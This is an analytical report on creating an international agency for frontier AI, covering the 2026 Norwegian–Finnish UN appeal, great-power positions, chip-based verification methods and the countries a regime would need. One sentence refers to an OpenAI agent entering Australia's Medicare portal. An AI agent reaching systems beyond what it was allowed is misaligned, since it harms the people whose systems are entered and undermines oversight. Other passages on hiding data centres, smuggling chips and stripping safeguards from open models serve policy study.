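Private ownership of AI companies is a fairly small obstacle, because inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear plants and chemical factories. Governments that join the relevant treaties pass laws that require access. The number of companies matters more than who owns them, and Belfield thought that an agency could concentrate on five to ten. If trends continued, he wrote, the largest training run in 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. The developer would have to invest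 hundreds of billions of dollars in total, which almost no company could afford.

An agency could also leave governments to regulate their own companies. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whether each country regulates its AI developers properly, much as ICAO checks how countries supervise aviation. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter American data centres. But a government that wanted to protect its companies could pass good laws and enforce them badly.

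Some AI companies now ask for international oversight. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the appeal he launched with Finland in 2026 responded to concerns raised by AI company representatives, according to Anews. Companies can easily support an agency while it is still a distant prospect. But Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said politicians were losing control of the firms that make the technology, not of the technology itself, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

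### One technology with many uses

Nuclear fission matters in world politics mainly because of weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI, by contrast, is useful to banks, hospitals, armies and schools, most of which already have regulators. AI Frontiers argues that governments should improve these regulators instead of treating AI as a weapon. The article compares AI with physics degrees, which also help a country build weapons but which nobody controls like weapons. The comparison is not very convincing, because one physicist can help only a few projects at a time, while a developer can copy a model without limit.

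Supporters of an agency can answer that it would deal only with frontier models, leaving a bank's loan software or a hospital's scheduling tool to national regulators. Belfield and OpenAI's leaders both limited their proposals in this way.

AI Frontiers' other point is harder to answer. Even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas a somewhat better AI model usually brings only a somewhat greater advantage, so there is no obvious point at which an agency should step in. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material is also a chosen figure, and some physicists dispute it, but it corresponds roughly to one bomb. Governments have been looking for an AI equivalent since the 2024 Seoul summit but haven't agreed on one.

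The article allows one exception. Superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and then whether one had it would matter as much as whether one had nuclear weapons. The article calls this idea ambiguous and unproven, while OpenAI's leaders had proposed their agency because they expected it. Much of the disagreement over the analogy is therefore about how powerful AI will become, and studying the IAEA can't settle that.

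### Great powers and foreign inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from the inspections it requires of other members, although they let the IAEA into some civilian plants. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting two of those five, the United States and China, because their companies build the most capable models.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer precedent, since the same rules apply to great powers and small states. Wasil explains that the OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" in a suspected country at 12 hours' notice. But no member asked for one in its first 25 years. Members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the rules, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in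 Ukraine, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation when Wasil wrote that November.

Wasil still thought inspections worthwhile, because they give all governments information from a source that many of them trust. He also questioned the assumption that an AI agreement must last forever. Some researchers want a single international laboratory to do the most dangerous AI research, and a ban on such research elsewhere. Inspectors would have to enforce the ban only until the laboratory had learned how to control very advanced systems. Wasil guessed that the laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this, depending on politics.

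Smaller steps may be easier to accept. Belfield would begin by checking whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, which requires no access to any building. Later the agency could monitor chips remotely with cryptographic methods, and only then send inspectors. But even cooperation on safety can expose secrets. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that more complex technology required more trust between the two sides.

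By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and perhaps to compare testing practices, but neither government had offered to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

### Slow agencies, fast technology

The IAEA Statute took effect about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech in December 1953. By early December 2026, almost as much time had passed since OpenAI's leaders published their post. AI agents had gone from a novelty to a security problem in that time, but governments had only asked each other to explore the idea of an IAEA for AI.

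Spielkamp said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. He therefore wanted the EU and the American government to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker, but it would not protect countries that have no power over the companies, and governments could enforce existing laws while negotiating an agreement.

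Belfield's answer to the problem of speed is to start before a treaty exists. The IAEA itself began with modest rules that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He set out five phases for AI:

1. AI safety institutes would test the next generation of models.
2. Their network would share results and methods.
3. The summits would turn this work into common safeguards.
4. Governments would begin to monitor whether companies and states kept to the safeguards.
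5. Auditors would try out inspections of data centres.

The institutes have done part of the first two phases, where their testers could act alone. The third phase stalled when governments failed to agree on risk thresholds, and the summits still lack the permanent secretariat that Belfield recommended. Spielkamp's warning about delay is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, but much of the delay came from governments that would not decide, and a different institutional model would not have changed that.

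### What would countries get in return?

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly because the NPT recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no such input, because countries can find ways round export controls on chips, so the controls do little more than delay them.

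Belfield proposes offering countries access to the best chips in return for certified rules. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz describes, adds a duty to share the benefits of AI widely. Both plans could attract countries that want data centres but have no chip industry. They offer much less to China, whose main complaint is that the United States already restricts its access to chips. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will consider an agreement unfair if it makes one country's lead permanent, which is how the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan.

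Developments in 2026 made it harder to arrange an exchange of AI access for inspections. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their AI abilities, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A government that can download a capable Chinese model without conditions has less reason to accept inspections in return for an American one. The US government had also shown in June that it might withhold the newest American models even from allies, so poorer countries could reasonably doubt a promise of access.

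### The Norwegian–Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, governments came closer to asking for an agency than they had before. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at the UN with the signatures of 22 leaders. Some newspapers reported this as 22 states, but *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 20 countries, because two of the leaders were Finnish and another was the president of the European Commission.

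The signatories word their request cautiously. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" before mentioning a new institution, and then ask them only to explore creating one. The institution should be able to "enable verification", which could mean sending its own inspectors or simply agreeing on methods for others to use. OpenAI's leaders had gone further in 2023 by asking for an authority that could restrict a model's release. The signatories also do not ask companies to slow down, and they reject the idea, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026).

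Guterres endorsed the idea the same day and repeated the signatories' wording almost exactly, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) shows. Two months later in Bridgetown, he proposed a framework without treaty obligations, much less than the agency he had favoured in 2023.

The two sponsors left open where the institution would belong. Stubb said he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it just because of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped that the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because these groups are more focused. But only five of the first 20 signatories belong to the G20, and neither Norway nor Finland is a member.

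By 20 November, 32 states had signed, which is a sixth of the UN's members and fewer than half the number that approved the IAEA Statute in 1956 (81). The states missing at the launch matter more than the total. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. Russia, Italy and Poland had not signed either. The IAEA Statute needed ratifications from at least three of five particular countries, and only one of those five, Canada, signed the appeal in September.

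Mark Robinson, a specialist in science diplomacy, has proposed a much faster timetable, with an international AI agency by 2028. If governments had begun work on the day of the Norwegian–Finnish appeal, they would have had 27 months until the end of 2028. The IAEA took 43 months to found, even though a superpower wanted the agency and wrote the first draft of its statute. A small office to collect incident reports might be possible by 2028, but an inspectorate with access to American and Chinese laboratories would need both governments to change their positions first.

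### Opposition from Washington and doubts in Moscow

President Trump spoke against the whole approach at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran reports that he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence, and added, "we won't allow that to happen". The second remark goes further than a refusal to join. Other countries could legally set up an agency without the United States, as the IAEA's founders could have done, but it would have no right to inspect most of the leading developers. Washington could also put pressure on governments that took part.

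Trump's opposition makes an agency less likely but has no bearing on how it should be designed. A later president could reverse his position, as he reversed Biden's policy, and Stubb still thinks guardrails are in the interest of both the United States and China. It would be unwise to plan on such a change, or to treat one administration's position as permanent when an agency might take a decade to build.

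Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He said that governments may keep their most advanced work secret, and that AI spreads quickly, has huge numbers of users and can be built into many other systems. He also considered the Pentagon's attitude an important factor. The Russian foreign ministry has resisted new international rules on military AI, so his conclusion suits his employer. He was also responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, which the Norwegian–Finnish signatories had not made. But his doubts about verification apply to their proposal too, and they have not said what an inspector would count or measure.

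## Could inspectors check AI as they check nuclear material?

An inspector checking an AI agreement would mostly count computer chips. A large data centre is hard to hide and few companies can make the chips inside it, so Vadim Kozyulin's claim that verification is practically impossible is too strong. But an inspector would learn less from counting chips than from weighing plutonium, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather.

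### What an inspector could count

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries need large plants to produce this material, inspectors can weigh it, and a kilogram that goes into one bomb cannot go into another. The dangerous object in AI is the trained model, which is a file. The IAEA's material balance compares stocks with receipts and shipments. This method fails for models because a developer that ships a copy still has the original.

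Most researchers who study verification have therefore focused on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that chips are easier to monitor than the other things a developer needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

| | Nuclear material | Trained models | AI chips |
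|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | The ability to train the best ones | The most advanced chips and the factories for them |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms | Very little | Chips, buildings, electricity use |
| What people can copy | Nothing | The whole model, at almost no cost | The design, but only with an advanced factory |
| What a violation looks like | Missing material or a secret plant | A forbidden release or use | Undeclared chips, or declared chips doing forbidden work |

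New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors. An agency could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

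Chips already in use would be harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and legal powers should do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner.

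### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Suppose that an agreement requires outside checks on any training run above 10^26 operations, a threshold that Belfield described as a standard for extra scrutiny. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If 40% of that is useful work, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the run needs:

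10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to build a model of the same ability. Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation required halves about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. In late 2025 Ho and others estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. The table shows how many chips the developer would need for a 100-day run at each rate.

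| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 134 |

These rates are very uncertain. The 2024 estimate has a range of about 1.8-fold to more than fivefold a year, gains differ between tasks, and nobody knows whether either rate will last. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further.

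Even at the slower rate in the table, inspectors would soon have trouble detecting sites. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The original run would need a site nearly three times that size. After one year, a site for an equally capable model would be slightly too small to detect reliably, and after three years it would draw only about one megawatt, a 27-fold reduction. Improvements in bomb design since 1945 have never cut the plutonium needed by that much in three years.

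A limit fixed at 10^26 operations would therefore soon miss models as capable as the ones that first worried governments. To still cover such models after three years, governments would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. Each cut would cover more developers and smaller sites.

There is also pressure to raise limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26. A government that wants to watch only the most advanced models should raise the limit over time, while one that wants to keep a particular ability out of reach should lower it.

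In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues call for a way to halt the largest training runs. They suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit on computation, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can hold back any given ability forever. They see verification as a way to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

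### Six ways to check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods by how much help they require from the country under suspicion. Rivals are likely to argue most about access, and the methods that are quickest to set up are not always the easiest for them to accept. The table combines estimates from Ansari and two other surveys: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

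| Method | What governments would learn | How ready it is | What a rival would have to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | Less than a year to set up | Reports from owners, with spot checks |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now | Inspectors and cameras on site |
| Hardware-based reporting | Where a chip is or how much it has computed | About 2–3 years for added devices, 5½–8 for new chips to spread | Monitoring equipment in or beside its chips |
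| Checks on declared workloads | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Experimental, perhaps a few years | Confidential checks on code, data and models |
| Evaluators inside companies | What a model can do and how staff handle it | In use where companies agree | Access to models, records and staff |
| Intelligence gathering | Signs of large hidden sites or secret projects | In use | Nothing |

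#### Registers and inspections

Scher and Thiergart describe a simple procedure in which governments declare their AI data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. If necessary, the inspectors leave cameras behind to make sure nobody moves the chips. If 300 of 30,000 declared chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 chips chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

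Researchers disagree about how feasible a register is. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) gives a low feasibility rating to a similar idea, confidential lists of all the hardware in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement, whereas Krawec points out that no international body can yet demand the lists. A register would therefore be easy to run, but it would be hard to get governments to authorise one.

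Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Wasil and colleagues describe how the 1991 START treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stay at certain missile sites around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits, which Russia stopped in 2022. A data centre would also be harder to inspect than a missile site in one respect, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing.

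#### Reporting by the hardware

A chip could help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as new but not invasive, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later international agreements. The method works only if each chip's digital key stays secret, because another machine with the key could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-funded state, and expect more secure ones to take at least two years.

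Chips could also count their own operations. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small blocks, taking up less than 1% of each chip, would count its operations against an allowance that a regulator had approved. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers these the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version. Enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that, between 2032 and 2034 if work began now.

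Separate devices beside the chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop them and another year to make and install them. Harack and colleagues think some devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work at best. Their more important argument is that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could rule out a hidden function in a chip the other had designed, but the two rivals could build a simpler device together.

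#### Checks on declared work

A more ambitious method would check what the chips have been doing. Proposals differ in detail, but the main steps are similar:

1. The operator declares each large job. It also records a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, which it computes from the model, program and data. The code reveals none of them, but if the operator later changes the files, they will no longer match it.
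2. The verifier compares the time the chips could have worked with the time the declared jobs needed.
3. It selects some jobs and has parts of them run again in a small data centre that both sides have secured.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building, so the verifier never sees the developer's secrets.

The second step resembles the IAEA's material balance, and measurement error limits it in the same way. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips and the verifier can account for their work over 100 days to within 2%, leaving an uncertainty of 100,000 chip-days. The check would catch the original training run, which took 2.9 million chip-days. After three years of threefold annual improvement, an equally capable model would need only about 107,000 chip-days, just above the margin of error. At the sixfold rate it would need about 13,400, well within the margin.

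The experimental evidence is still thin. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the computer operators in that work were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current of one Nvidia H200 chip and included training that did not match the declared work. This is a more relevant test, but a data centre has thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but so far it is only an outline design.

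#### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators would examine the model itself and could tell governments whether it is dangerous. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as covering how developers train a model, what it can do and whether anyone has tested it properly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company management once training passed a compute threshold.

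The American and British institutes have tested models before release, with the developers' consent. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties in doing this between rivals. The evaluators have to know that they are testing the model the company actually uses, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure the danger accurately. Britain's institute has tried a partial solution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. They ran a safety test inside a protected part of a chip, where neither side should be able to see the other's data. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could still break into current versions of this technology. Even with better chips, the tests might not measure the danger accurately.

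#### Intelligence gathering

Governments can look for secret projects without anyone's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and human sources. Human sources may be the best of these. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed a secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran while belonging to the convention that banned it. Frontier AI projects employ many people who could do the same. Baker and colleagues therefore treat whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as ways to check compliance with an agreement without much preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

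Krawec's most feasible proposal is a public AI version of the IAEA's database of open sources, which gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to review. An independent group could build it without permission from any government or company. It would be incomplete, but it would help governments notice when a declaration did not match the public record.

### How far to trust the estimates

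Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think this holds even if training methods improve quickly and developers can spread a training run across many sites. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that verification could become possible if researchers first solve a long list of technical problems.

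A small group of people has produced many of the published estimates, so these surveys are less independent than they look. Miles Brundage is an author of both surveys, and Scher contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues. Ansari took his timetable for new chips from earlier work led by Onni Aarne, another of Harack's co-authors. No government has tried these methods on a rival, and the IAEA's experience in Iraq suggests that unexpected problems would appear in use.

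The surveys also disagree about how much time is left. Ansari warns that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least mature, and that other countries may learn to make advanced chips before those methods are ready. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for such chips will remain infeasible in the coming years. They worry more about existing chips, because hidden data centres become harder to find as training needs fewer chips. They assessed only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty.

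### What a chip count would miss

The clearest gap in inspection concerns models that developers have already published. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run smaller versions on ordinary computers. Modifying a published model, even to remove its safeguards, takes far too little computation to reach any legal threshold, and inspecting every large data centre would not detect it.

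Small training runs are a similar problem. Chip smuggling, which Gomes also describes, shows that governments can lose track of a significant amount of hardware. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, too few to complete the 10^26 run in 100 days but nearly five times as many as the threefold example requires after three years.

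Agreements about training also cover little of what happens afterwards. A correct chip register would have contained nothing unusual on the day OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. To catch such a case, a verifier would need to know what models are doing as well as where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult because it means knowing about every copy of a model in use. They suggest keeping the model inside a secure data centre and monitoring that building closely, which is possible only if the developer has not published the model.

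Secrecy limits every method of inspection that requires access. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposal for checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about companies' confidential information. AI companies have at least as much to protect, since a thief can use a stolen model immediately. The location of a data centre is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites, some governments may hesitate to disclose even locations.

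Military AI is even harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of effort, because weapons move and armed forces will not let a rival examine their software. They advise governments to build AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspectors could at least visit the civilian ones. An agreement could exclude military systems, as the Bridgetown summit's agenda did, but that would leave out some of the uses that rivals fear most.

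### Which promises governments could check

With enough political will, governments could check some promises within about a year. They could confirm that a company has published its promised safety policy, that the chips in a declared data centre match a register, and that a joint research project is spending its money as agreed. They could also be fairly confident that no country had secretly built a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts. None of this requires new technology, although checking chips against the register requires inspectors whom rival countries will admit.

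A promise not to exceed a set amount of computation is harder to check. If the work on monitoring devices and neutral data centres goes well, governments could perhaps verify such a promise for large declared sites in about five years. The same equipment could confirm that the model a company offers to the public is the one that evaluators tested. For now, governments have to rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU's law and the former American order both relied on figures that companies reported themselves.

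Promises to report every serious incident are also hard to check, because the company usually holds the only records. Harack and colleagues say only that governments may be able to verify arrangements for detecting AI emergencies after five years of effort. Until then, the channel between Washington and Beijing will depend on honest reports, with whistleblowers and spies as a partial check.

No known method would let governments verify that nobody is training a dangerous model on a few hundred chips or misusing a model that is already public. But if a developer breaks a promise not to publish the most capable models, anyone can see the release and download the model to test how capable it is, without an inspector or a rival's permission. By then, however, the copies cannot be recalled.

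## Which tasks need which countries?

A limit on training large models would fail if either the United States or China refused checks, but a scientific report on the same models could succeed even if both governments disliked it. A host can therefore draw up a separate guest list for each task, based on whose absence would make the task fail and what information the participants would have to share.

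| Task | Who must take part | Who can stay out at first | What participants must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Independent scientists from many regions | Any single government | Published research, and ideally companies' own data |
| Exchange of sensitive test results | Governments with skilled testers, secure computers and access to unreleased models | Rivals, and states that do no testing | Prompts, scores and weaknesses in safeguards |
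| Warning of serious incidents | States that host developers, and any state an incident could reach | Nobody | What happened, to which systems, and how to stop it |
| Common standards | States with leading developers or large markets | States that do not yet accept the rules | Their laws and how they enforce them |
| Verification of limits | Every state that could break the limit, and the makers of advanced chips | States with few advanced chips | Where the chips are and what they compute |

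### Scientists and testers

A scientific assessment needs good evidence and authors whom many governments trust. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent report for the IPCC, the UN climate panel. Government delegates approve the key documents line by line, but their changes must agree with the scientists' full report. No single government is essential to an assessment. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the panel, but the panel's authors can still cite American research.

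An AI panel has less to cite. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) points out that companies do most AI research in private. A company that withholds its data could therefore damage the assessment more than a government that refuses to nominate an expert.

The number of countries that can share test results depends on what the results contain. In the first joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, American, British and Singaporean testers met every week, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They ran the tests on two software platforms to see how well the tools worked together. They also told each other how much randomness they had allowed in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. They could share these details safely because anyone could already download the model.

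Only a small group of governments should see details such as a list of prompts that made an unreleased model design a pathogen, because every additional reader could leak them. If each government that sees the list has an independent 2% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten governments and 64% with 50. The group can still tell everyone its conclusion, for example that a model's safeguards fail in a particular language.

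Even the United States is not needed for every test. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants in the network's exercise on languages, including Kenya and the EU but not the United States. Tests of unreleased models do need the United States, because most of the leading companies outside China are American.

### Who has to hear a warning

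Incident warnings need the widest membership, because nobody knows in advance whose computers an AI agent will enter. A few governments host the leading developers and would send most of the warnings, but any country might need to receive one. If the United States and China each kept a separate channel to every other UN member, there would be 383 channels. A shared centre would need 193, one for each member.

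Members of the IAEA set a precedent for acting quickly in 1986, when they adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl accident. A government that joins must tell other countries about an accident whose radiation could reach them, but it does not have to reveal how its reactors work.

An AI warning could describe the damage without revealing much about the model, but a warning that describes an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A centre could give the affected country the details at once and tell everyone else after the repair. It would also have to make sure somebody reads the warning, which is hard when low-income countries have only six incident response teams between them.

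### Four kinds of institution

Ho and colleagues sorted the proposals of 2023 into four kinds of institution, each with its own reasons for admitting or excluding states:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate. Broad membership would make it more legitimate but might make it harder for its experts to agree.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. It would need the states that host frontier developers.
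- A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or builds advanced AI for countries the market serves poorly. It might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for war.
- An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models for joint work on safety. It might limit membership to stop people copying those models.

The Collaborative does none of the five tasks in the table, but it could give poorer countries a reason to help with them. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to its AI in return for stricter regulation. The plans of 2023 are useful but incomplete, because the eight functions they list do not include incident warnings, which governments in 2026 treated as one of the most urgent tasks.

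### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out in detail how an International AI Organization could certify states' regulation of their own companies. The plan leaves out military AI and has four steps:

1. The organization sets minimum rules together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state puts the rules into law. For example, it could require licences for AI companies, for large data centres and for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, an illustrative figure.
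3. The organization examines the law and the state's ability to enforce it, and decides whether to certify the state.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The third step is meant to catch governments that pass good laws but enforce them badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes international rules against money laundering, does something similar. It judges countries on 11 results as well as on their laws, and publishes lists of those whose controls are weak.

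Civil aviation provides the model for the penalty. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, publishes the results of its audits but relies on governments to enforce its standards. If a country falls short, American regulators can ban its airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so the airlines may lose access to some of the world's largest markets. Countries that fall short can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

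Trager and colleagues would go further and make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Punishing violators, which usually takes political effort, would become the default. However, if one large market left, others might follow until the arrangement collapsed.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for the United States. American regulators help enforce the aviation rules, whereas an AI organization would first have to certify the United States, whose government rejects global regulation. If the United States stayed out, members would have to stop importing American AI, and few could do without it. They would also struggle to keep out Chinese open-weight models, because downloads don't pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical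 goods. The threat of trade restrictions would probably work best on countries with a growing AI industry that needs foreign customers or chips.

### Small clubs and universal bodies

Existing organisations handle membership in very different ways. The table also includes CERN, the European physics laboratory that Ho and colleagues use as one model for their Safety Project.

| Organisation | Members | What members do | What happens to other states |
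|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Almost every state | Nominate experts and approve summaries | They can read the reports |
| ICAO | 193 states | Agree on minimum rules and accept audits | Airlines from badly supervised countries may lose routes |
| FATF | About 40 | Write rules and assess each other | They may appear on a public list of risky countries |
| CERN | About 25, mostly European | Pay for shared research | They can use the published results |

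FATF is the most interesting case for a host who wants a small group with wide influence. About 40 members write the rules, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, mostly through regional groups. Ho and colleagues say that many states adopt the rules because they think doing so is in their own interest. Being put on one of FATF's lists of countries with weak controls can also make foreign banks wary of a country. An AI club could have similar influence if its members controlled something that other countries needed as much as they need the banking system. However, countries that follow FATF's rules without being members have less say in writing them, and an AI club would face the same complaint.

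CERN shows that a research body can begin with few members and little money. According to Siegele's *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, it started in 1952 in unused offices at the University of Copenhagen. But CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. An AI safety laboratory could not publish everything, because a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards would also help people who want to misuse the model. Its members would need to trust each other more than CERN's do, and it would probably need fewer of them.

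### Countries that make the chips

Some countries without a leading AI developer can determine whether an agreement works. The Netherlands and Japan have joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China. South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. If Taiwan and South Korea did not report their factories' shipments, a chip register would start with large gaps.

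These suppliers would also have to keep developers from avoiding training limits by moving projects to states outside the agreement. States with few advanced chips can safely stay out only as long as they have few, so exporters would have to refuse large orders from outside the agreement or make registration a condition of sale. Their companies would lose business as a result, which gives the exporting states good reason to demand a say in the rules. However, the Netherlands was not among the ten states in the testing agreement at Bletchley and is represented in the institutes' network only through the EU.

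Taiwan is harder to include because it is not a UN member, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China claims it as its own territory. China would almost certainly stay away if the host invited Taiwan as a country, but without Taiwan, no participant could speak for the most important chip factories.

Other organisations have found ways to include Taiwan. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a customs territory, and takes part in APEC as "Chinese Taipei", the name it also uses in the Asian and Pacific group that applies FATF's rules. It has no seat in ICAO, a UN agency, although its airlines fly worldwide. A chip register would therefore do better to admit "jurisdictions" rather than states, and to stay outside the UN. A host could also invite TSMC, but the company cannot promise what Taiwan's customs officers will do. Beijing might object to any of these arrangements,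 so the host should settle the matter before sending invitations.

### Countries that bear the risk

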